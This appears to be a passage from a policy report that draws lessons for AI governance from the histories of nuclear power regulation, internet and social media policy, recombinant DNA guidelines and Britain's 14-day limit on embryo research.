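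The Kemeny Commission doubted that obeying government rules would be enough, and recommended that the industry also set and police its own standards. Utilities were already planning this, and their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979. About every two years, INPO sends a team, including staff from other utilities, to watch each plant operate for a couple of weeks. The team gives the plant a confidential grade, which affects what the company pays for insurance. Chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting. INPO also studies event reports from every plant and circulates the lessons.

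David Victor, a public policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, wants AI companies to create a similar system. He argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that the nuclear one worked because the industry supplied the best experts. Nuclear companies also had a strong motive, since another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and utilities earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Peer pressure sometimes needed government backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism helped to force out the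 company's leaders only after the shutdown.

Better reporting did not always lead to action, either. In 2001, after other plants found cracks around the nozzles in their reactor lids, NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

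### Chernobyl and Fukushima

In April 1986 operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of the reactor, which exploded. It had no containment building like those around American reactors. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run from a few thousand to tens of thousands. The Soviet Union had been slow to tell its neighbours, so governments agreed a treaty that year requiring early warning of accidents that could cross borders. In 1989 reactor operators founded a worldwide version of INPO, and a 1994 treaty committed countries to report on their plants' safety and review one another's reports.

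The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011 was about 14 metres high. The owner had planned for about 6 metres, although its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The water knocked out the power for the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the same conflict of interest that the US Congress had tried to end in 1974. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012.

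The NRC responded by requiring American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool a reactor after any kind of power failure. This is closer to what Wildavsky called resilience than to predicting tsunamis better.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts cost about $39 million and received its operating licence in 1960, four years after its owners applied to build it. Seabrook in New Hampshire cost over $6 billion and took 17 years. By Walker and Wellock's figures, Yankee Rowe cost about $220 per kilowatt of capacity and Seabrook more than $5,200. Adjusted for general inflation, the cost per kilowatt still rose more than fivefold.

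The energy economist Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that the real cost of new American reactors had risen by 142% between 1971 and 1978. He mainly blamed tighter safety rules. As more reactors were built, regulators kept finding new problems and the chance of an accident somewhere rose, so they tried to make every plant safer. Companies often had to change designs during construction and tear out finished work.

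Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries in 2016. Among American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs almost tripled between those begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, so the rules that followed the accident cannot explain the whole increase. Costs rose much less in France and fell in South Korea, where builders repeated similar designs. This suggests that a country can license reactors without runaway costs, though the study left out interest payments and therefore part of the cost of delay.

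In 2020 Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the construction costs of American nuclear plants. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision, not from equipment. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that rise. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These findings weaken the case that regulation alone made reactors expensive. But some soft costs, such as paying crews to wait for an inspection, are partly due to regulation, so no study can separate the causes cleanly.

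Utilities had other reasons to stop building. In the 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast, and interest rates rose. They cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, and they ordered no new ones for decades after 1978. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a total cost of roughly $35 billion.

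### Deaths from reactors and from doing without them

In *The Lancet* in 2007, Markandya and Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A terawatt-hour supplies about 100,000 American homes for a year.

The ranking holds even with a much higher count of deaths from Chernobyl, which critics say such figures underestimate. In 2006 the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that Chernobyl would eventually cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe. About 2,300 people died as a result of the Fukushima evacuation. Reactors worldwide have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so these deaths come to about 0.2 per terawatt-hour, less than a hundredth of the rate for coal. Governments regulated most of these reactors strictly,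 so the figures are not evidence of how safe reactors would be under looser rules.

If safety rules kept utilities burning coal, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. Peter Lang argued in 2017 that a faster expansion could have prevented up to 9.5 million more. He assumed that reactors would have kept spreading and getting cheaper, as they seemed to do in the 1960s. But some of those early prices were misleading, because General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars selling plants at fixed prices to create a market.

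Studies of reactor closures give smaller but more reliable estimates. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety concerns, and its coal plants replaced almost all the lost power. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that pollution rose near those coal plants and that babies born there weighed less. After Fukushima, Japan closed reactors nationwide and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi concluded that the resulting drop in home heating killed more people than the accident itself. These are harms of regulatory delay, like the deaths of patients waiting for a drug, and they are just as hard to see.

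### Faster licences in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. He wanted more power for uses including military bases and AI data centres. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American nuclear operator, as complaining that "we're answering silly questions, not the important ones". Congress had already passed laws in 2019 and 2024 telling the agency to speed up.

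The NRC finished a new licensing framework, Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline in the 2019 law (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The older rules assumed that water cooled the reactor, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions. Under Part 53, a company can show that its design meets safety goals by using risk calculations developed from Rasmussen's. Officials expect this to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* supports the change, noting that only two reactors opened in nearly 40 years under the previous process. But cheap natural gas and Vogtle's overruns also discouraged utilities from building reactors.

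Some other changes loosen safeguards that Senator Anderson won in 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) relaxes the procedure for the compulsory hearings. A rule of 3 November sets strict timetables for hearings where opponents contest a licence, though National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers. That month the NRC also narrowed the role of its reactor safeguards committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

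Trump's orders also allow the energy and defence departments to authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC. The energy department inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power, so one agency can again promote a reactor and judge its safety. An NRC rule completed in autumn 2026 lets companies reuse data from these projects when they apply for a commercial licence. They must identify any differences between the original reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that the rule could let companies bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it will still review every design itself and has not lowered its standards.

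To do that, the NRC needs experienced staff, and it has been losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

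## The internet: a decision to wait

The US government paid for the network that became the internet, as it had paid for the first nuclear reactors. Congress made companies that wanted to own reactors apply for licences, but when companies moved onto the internet in the 1990s, Congress declared that the internet should stay free of regulation and protected them from many lawsuits.

### How Washington chose not to regulate

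In 1995 a New York court let an investment firm sue Prodigy, an online service, over messages that a user had posted. Prodigy deleted offensive posts, and the court reasoned that this made it a publisher, responsible for whatever it left up, as a newspaper is for what it prints. Four years earlier another court had ruled that CompuServe, which did not screen posts, was not liable for them. Companies were therefore legally safest if they did not remove any posts.

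Congress changed this in February 1996 with Section 230, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under this law, a website is not "the publisher or speaker" of what others post, and it is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. Someone defamed by a post can sue its writer but not the website. This protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. Section 230 also made it US policy to keep the market for internet services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

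When a government waits to regulate, people who are harmed can usually still sue. In the United States, Section 230 shielded websites from most liability for harm caused by their users' posts, so websites faced neither safety rules nor much threat of lawsuits over such harm.

The same 1996 Act made it a crime to show indecent material to children online, but the Supreme Court struck that part down in June 1997 because it restricted adults' speech. A few days later, on 1 July, the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, the adviser who directed the work, described it as a commitment by government not to act, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). President Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow the framework's principles. The first was that the private sector should lead.

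The framework's main argument was that officials could not keep up. Business models were changing so fast that rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", and rules for telephones and broadcasting would not fit the internet. The administration also applied something like Collingridge's reasoning to regulation itself, acting early to prevent rules that it expected to be hard to remove. It wanted countries to agree quickly that the internet would be free of tariffs, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

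The White House said it would reconsider the policy if companies failed to protect privacy, and it warned that government might have to act if they did not protect children's data. In October 1998, Congress required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. But the law covered only sites aimed at children and sites whose operators knew that a user was a child. Social networks later set their minimum age at 13 and asked for a date of birth, and many younger children gave a false one.

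### The case for permissionless innovation

Defenders of this approach call it permissionless innovation, the title of a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. They think people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can show that serious harm will result. The internet is their favourite example. The historian Janet Abbate, in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), contrasts it with the old American telephone system. AT&T controlled that system and even fought to stop sales of the Hush-A-Phone, an attachment that gave callers some privacy. On the internet, people could connect whatever they liked to the ends of the network, and it would carry the data.

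Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, argued for openness on the Internet Governance Project's website in March 2025. He says nobody knows how a transformative technology will affect society until people use it, and officials can usefully look ahead three or four years at most. Openness disrupted established businesses and created security problems, but people corrected known faults as they went along and kept the benefits of rapid growth. He thinks that if governments had controlled the internet early, telephone companies would have protected their revenue, authoritarian states would have demanded censorship and copyright owners would have restricted file transfers.

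He supports this with the history of OSI, a set of networking standards that governments and telephone companies negotiated through official bodies. Starting in 1990, the US government required its agencies to buy OSI equipment, but the internet's simpler standards already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. This is good evidence that officials can back the wrong design, though a government can set safety rules without choosing the design.

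The internet's openness also depended on earlier regulation. An appeals court overturned the ban on the Hush-A-Phone in 1956, and in 1968 the Federal Communications Commission made AT&T accept other companies' equipment on its lines. Internet firms could start without permission partly because AT&T had lost the power to refuse it.

The market certainly grew. The White House predicted that internet commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. American retailers sold about $28 billion of goods online in 2000 and about $1.2 trillion in 2024. These totals do not show how much would have been sold under stricter rules, but some narrower studies compare places or periods with different rules:

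- Josh Lerner studied a 2008 US court ruling that reduced the copyright risk of storing customers' recordings remotely. He estimated that it brought American cloud-computing firms at least $700 million of extra investment over the next two and a half years, compared with Europe.
- Goldfarb and Tucker found in 2011 that European privacy rules had made banner advertisements about 65% less effective at changing what people said they would buy.
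- Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's stricter privacy law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

These are real drawbacks of regulation, although some of the lost apps and advertisements may have relied on data that people did not want to share. The studies also do not explain why the largest internet companies are American. The United States had more venture capital, leading universities and a huge market with one main language. China built very large internet companies under heavy censorship, while keeping many foreign rivals out. Light regulation probably helped American firms grow, but nobody has shown that it had to be that light for them to succeed.

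### Was there a chance to secure the network?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, uses the internet as a warning against waiting. It argues that engineers designed the network for a small, trusted community and that researchers pointed out its weaknesses early. In its account, policymakers responded to incidents one at a time, and after the network became commercial it was too late to fix the basic design.

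Mueller reviewed a draft of that report and answered, "There was no such opportunity." He dates the supposed opportunity to around 1975, when personal computers did not exist. That was six years before engineers defined the Internet Protocol and about 15 before the public could use the network. He calls it anachronistic to expect regulators of that time to have secured a global network that nobody was planning to build.

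Both sides discuss the Morris worm, the first program to spread by itself across the internet. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988. It clogged machines by copying itself over and over. The best account of the damage is *Computer Security* (1989), by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of about 60,000 connected computers, though a Harvard researcher put the number at 1,000 to 3,000. Estimates of the cost ran from $100,000 to $10 million. The worm was partly a near miss, because it destroyed no files but experts thought a few changes would have let it do so.

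The worm had four ways of getting into a computer. It guessed passwords, exploited a flaw in a program called fingerd, misused a testing feature in the mail program sendmail, and moved between machines that had been set to trust each other. Researchers had warned about some of these weaknesses long before:

| Year | Warning or decision | The network at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | A RAND researcher describes how intruders could get into shared computers | Not yet built |
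| 1972 | An Air Force study describes the type of flaw later found in fingerd | About two dozen nodes |
| 1972 | Computer scientists reject a plan to identify senders | About two dozen nodes |
| 1973 | An engineer warns that passwords are easy to guess | 37 nodes |
| 1976 | The military has working network encryption | Internet Protocol not yet defined |
| 1988 | The Morris worm spreads | About 60,000 computers |
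| 1989 | GAO calls for a central security group | Over 60,000 computers |
| 1998 | Hackers warn senators that the internet is unsafe | Over 30 million computers |

The flaw in fingerd was a buffer overflow. The program did not check whether incoming data would fit in the space set aside for it, so an intruder could send too much and overwrite part of the computer's memory with their own instructions. Shostack + Friends' *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes a description of this attack from the 1972 study. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (1973), Metcalfe complained that people on the ARPANET, the military-funded research network that preceded the internet, were using their first names or initials as passwords. Two high school students had already obtained one system's most powerful password.

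So the warnings about two of the worm's four methods came 15 or 16 years before it. The other two relied on software written in the 1980s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* puts the warnings "decades earlier", which is an exaggeration for these flaws. But Mueller is also wrong to treat the idea of a warning in 1968 as absurd. Ware's *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967) set out the dangers of letting many people use one computer remotely. In October 1967, two years before the ARPANET carried its first message, the agency that would build it organised a task force on computer security, according to the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*. However, the task force's job was to protect classified information, not a public network.

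Knowing about a weakness is not enough without a fix that works. At a seminar in January 1972, Peter Denning and others considered making the network identify the sender of each message. Denning told Xconomy that most people in the room preferred anonymity. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who designed the internet's core protocols, later suggested building in encryption, but Stanford CIS reports that US intelligence agencies objected.

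Neither change would have stopped the worm. GAO explains that the worm infected the computers at the ends of the network, while the network only carried it. An encrypted network would have carried it too. Identification might have helped investigators find Morris, but it would not have stopped the many infected machines that were attacking neighbours already set up to trust them. Mueller is right that the 1970s warnings were mostly about computers and their operating systems, and redesigning the network would not have fixed those problems.

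His explanation, that nobody could have known, is only partly right, because civilians went without security technology as a result of secrecy as well as ignorance. Alex McKenzie, who helped to build the ARPANET, agrees that nobody in 1969 expected it to become "a worldwide commercial thing". But the armed forces understood the danger well enough to protect themselves. They began designing network encryption in 1973, had it working by 1976, and moved their traffic to a separate network in 1983 because they saw the growing ARPANET as a risk. Fidler (2017), in *Cybersecurity governance*, calls the absence of security technology from the early internet "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise", and found that the Defense Department restricted it to military networks.

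A better opportunity came just after the worm. In the seven years to 1989, the network had grown from about 200 computers to over 60,000, and the government was planning a faster successor that it compared to a superhighway. Officials could expect many more users, even without foreseeing smartphones. They also still had control, because five federal agencies paid for the main research networks and could have refused to connect any site that allowed weak passwords or ignored known flaws. More than a month after the worm, several suppliers had still not sent customers fixes for the flaws it exploited.

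GAO recommended that the agencies form a group to set security policy for the whole internet. The agencies had already set up emergency response centres, but each site still decided how much security it wanted. In May 1998, seven hackers told senators that their computers, software and networks were unsafe (Timberg, 2015, *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened*). By then, the public had been online for years and no agency controlled access.

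Rules in 1989 would have closed some easy routes for intruders, but they would not have secured the internet, because companies later connected millions of personal computers running new software with new flaws. The rules might also have slowed the internet's growth, since the official network managers valued the flexibility of letting each site decide for itself. Policymakers seem to have missed a modest chance to improve security in 1989 rather than a decisive one in 1975.

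The cost of missing it is unknown. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives "millions of dollars annually" for the United States, but also cites consumer losses of 0.9–4.1% of GDP, or about $260 billion to $1.2 trillion. Neither figure separates losses due to early design from losses to crimes that would have happened on any large network.

### Social media and children

For social media, the harm has been harder to establish. Facebook admitted only people with a college, school or workplace email address until September 2006, when it opened to anyone aged 13 or over. Smartphones then let teenagers use such services all day. The share of American teenagers who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. The psychologist Jean Twenge drew wide public attention to the possible connection in 2017. In 2021 Frances Haugen,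 a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise social media caused. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, thinks it is a major cause, and points out that the rise began in several countries at about the time teenagers got smartphones. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that the timing proves little and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Changes in screening and in willingness to report symptoms may also explain some of the increase. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of over 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. That average could still hide serious harm to a minority.

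Some of the best causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one after another. In a 2022 paper, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students at colleges that had just received Facebook with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. They reported that Facebook worsened students' mental health, on average by about a fifth as much as losing a job does. But these college students used a website without today's video feeds, so the result may not apply to a 12-year-old on TikTok.

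Experiments in which individuals give up social media have mixed results, and they could miss much of the benefit of a limit that applies to everyone. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with friends who are still online, but if the whole class quits, they can meet in other ways.

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the population, but it did not conclude that the services were safe. There is much less dispute about specific crimes, such as adults using social media to groom children or blackmail them with sexual images. In one case, a British coroner found in 2022 that online material about self-harm had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017.

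### The rules arrive

The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022 and applied it to the largest platforms from August 2023. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to children, and reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, but the main duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025. Websites must now use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Australia went further and barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social networks from 10 December 2025. It fines companies that do not take reasonable steps to comply, but not children or parents.

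The European law has worked fastest against a new product. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks as the Act required. The Commission opened a case within weeks, and by August TikTok had promised to withdraw the rewards permanently. Older features have taken longer. The Commission did not impose its first fine until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and a lack of openness about advertising and data. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling and autoplay broke the law.

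In Britain, visits to the largest pornography site fell by nearly half in the two weeks after age checks began. The number of daily users of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, roughly doubled to over 1.4 million and then partly fell back. Many of those users were probably adults who did not want to prove their age, so neither figure measures how many children the checks protected.

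Australian platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15, since many had several. But by spring the regulator reported that a substantial number of children still had accounts, and it was investigating some of the biggest platforms. The regulator has begun a study that will follow more than 4,000 children and their families for at least two years, so firm evidence about their health will take time.

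The United States has relied more on its courts. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Lawyers found a way around part of Section 230 by suing over design features such as endless scrolling instead of what users had posted. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negligent towards a young woman who had started using their services as a small child, and awarded her $6 million. A day earlier a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Both companies said they would appeal.

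Even the larger sum is less than Meta earns in a day, but thousands of similar claims were pending. If enough of them succeed, companies will have a strong reason to change their designs.

### Harm in the meantime, and lock-in

A child who turned 13 in 2012 was 26 by the time Britain's age checks and Australia's limit took effect. If social media harms teenagers, these rules came too late for that generation. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because governments had little evidence to act on before about 2017. The next eight years are harder to excuse, at least for grooming and blackmail, which governments could have acted on without settling the dispute about depression.

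Lock-in was a separate problem that made these rules harder to apply. In 2006 Facebook had about 12 million users and had only recently stopped checking where they studied or worked. By 2025 a government that wanted to know which users were children had to make platforms check the ages of tens of millions of adults too, many of whom objected. The companies had also become important enough for their home government to defend them. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

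Still, platforms are easier to change than the network underneath them. A company that runs its own service can quickly change it for every user, and platforms in Australia closed millions of accounts within weeks. The internet's basic protocols have no owner who can do this. Engineers published a replacement for the internet's addressing system in the 1990s, yet about half of Google's users still connect through the old one.

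Some security came later. The share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% in 2015 to over 80% in 2020, after browser makers began warning people about unencrypted sites and a non-profit group offered free certificates. This increase came four decades after Cerf and Kahn's proposal, and no law required it. Encryption protects data crossing the network, but not a computer with a weak password or a program with a buffer overflow.

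## Rules made before any disaster: gene splicing, embryo research and encryption

Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after poisonings, and investigators learned much of what they know about air safety from crashes. Congress set up licensing for nuclear power before any company had built a reactor, but after the atomic bombing of two cities. These histories show how governments react to disasters. They can't show how well early rules work, because when an early rule succeeds, there is no disaster for historians to study.

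Gene splicing, research on human embryos and the export of encryption are better tests, because scientists or officials restricted all three before there was visible harm. But these are famous cases rather than a random sample, and forgotten early rules may have turned out differently.

### A pause that scientists asked for

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. They usually put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is easy to grow. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so some scientists feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and spread disease, perhaps cancer, although nobody had fallen ill from such an experiment.

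In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers of gene splicing. The academy appointed a panel, which in July 1974 asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from cancer-causing viruses. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, the panel also wanted an international conference and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that some scientists thought the moratorium overcautious, but university and industry laboratories all observed it.

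About 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

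| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
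| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

The weakened bacteria could barely multiply outside a laboratory, so using them would protect the public even if a worker made a mistake. The scientists at Asilomar expected such strains to cut the risk by many orders of magnitude. They also agreed to put off some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. Because they were guessing at the risks, they wanted the precautions to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more.

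The NIH turned this plan into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, was in a hurry because, as he recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, scientists were becoming less committed to the voluntary agreement and several towns were threatening to write their own rules or ban the research. He issued the guidelines before his staff had finished the environmental study that the law seemed to require.

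### Thirty months to change the rules

Fredrickson admits that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was very unlikely to start an epidemic. After decades in laboratories, the strain survived poorly in the human gut.

The guidelines were supposed to change often, but they contained no procedure for changing them. The revision took until the end of 1978, and opponents of the research used disputes about procedure to slow it down. One group sued to stop all recombinant DNA work. In another lawsuit, a court refused to block an experiment that Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin had designed to measure the danger. By 1979 they and their colleagues had fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice did not become infected.

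The rules on gene splicing delayed scientists' work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard, which was trying to make human insulin in bacteria, had to take its work to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England. A rival team working with Genentech, a new company, made human insulin first. It had assembled the gene from chemicals, which avoided the strictest rules on human DNA.

The new version of the guidelines exempted many experiments and let the NIH director make further changes after 30 days' notice and a public meeting. Officials then relaxed the rules quickly, according to Johnson's chronology. In January 1980 they lowered the precautions for many experiments using K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 they exempted K-12 research. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee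 instead voted 17 to 3 to relax them further but keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money.

### What the guidelines left out

The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by threatening to withdraw grants. Other federal agencies soon applied them to research they funded. Companies were free to ignore them, though most said they would comply. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

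The guidelines also addressed only accidents, not deliberate harm. In June 1982 the NIH committee decided not to add a ban on using gene splicing for biological weapons, reasoning that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty, and five Soviet scientists had joined the consensus at Asilomar, but the Soviet government was secretly running a huge weapons programme that used gene splicing. Guidelines from an American funding agency could not have stopped that programme.

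No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. The precautions may have prevented one, or the danger may have been tiny. For the most common experiments, a tiny danger is the much more likely explanation, because officials had exempted this work by 1981 and no epidemic followed, even though the number of laboratories then grew enormously. There is little evidence about the experiments that scientists put off, since hardly anyone did them without precautions. Johnson reports that by 1982 many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated. Fredrickson accepted that people might one day see the whole affair as a "social aberration", but still thought uncertainty had been a good reason for caution.

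He was probably right about the first stage. The pause lasted seven months and gave scientists time to design safer bacteria, much like the worked example in which regulators accept a small loss to hold a technology back during a test. The next two and a half years are harder to defend, because experts on infection already had much of the missing knowledge in 1976 and the NIH had no quick way to use it.

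### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. IVF let scientists study human embryos in a dish, and in 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Some people feared what unscrupulous scientists might do, and some thought embryos deserved special protection in law. Others stressed the medical benefits of research, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*.

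The Warnock committee's 1984 report proposed allowing research on embryos only for the first 14 days after fertilisation. At about that time the primitive streak appears, a faint band of cells that marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so many people found it easier to accept that it was not yet an individual. Warnock wanted a limit that inspectors could check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". She admitted that another number might have done as well.

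Britain came close to banning embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to give initial approval to a bill from Enoch Powell that would have done so, and the bill failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Five years later MPs voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue under the Warnock limit. The limit helped to win over people who disliked the research but were more worried that it would have no stopping point.

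The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made the limit law. Nobody may keep an embryo in a laboratory after 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, and anyone who does faces up to ten years in prison. To study embryos before then, a scientist needs a licence for each project from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which opened in 1991 and also licenses fertility clinics. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) calls the authority the first regulator of its kind in the world. The Act lists the purposes that can justify research, and ministers can add to the list with Parliament's approval. In 2001 they added the study of serious diseases, which opened the way for work on embryonic stem cells.

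So British scientists knew exactly what they could do, and many other countries that allow embryo research copied the 14-day limit. Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, finds it remarkable that the rule has lasted so long while allowing valuable research. One reason it lasted is that for 25 years it barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit.

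This case shows that a government can settle a bitter argument early enough for research to go ahead with public consent. It can't show whether an early rule prevents accidents, because the harm that worried people was moral. Someone who thinks an embryo has a right to life from fertilisation would say that the Act permits that harm every day.

### Proposals to move the line

In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit from 14 to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Scientists know little about how embryos develop after the second week, and supporters hope that studying this period will teach them more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for the change, says the present limit also discourages projects that would come close to 14 days.

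Some opponents reject all embryo research. Others accept the current 14-day limit but want scientists to learn more from those days before asking to extend it to 28. The HFEA considered that objection and rejected it. Moving the limit could also weaken people's confidence that it will hold, and that confidence was much of the limit's value in 1990.

Only Parliament can change the limit, as the HFEA acknowledges. In Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025), a health minister says the government has no current plans to do so. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by statutory instrument, which is quicker than passing a new Act. Lord Winston, an IVF pioneer, told the House that the HFEA itself was no longer fit for purpose. He complained that inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned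 it the next, although only the inspectors had changed (Hansard, 2026). The government replied that it could not reform the Act in the current session, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*.

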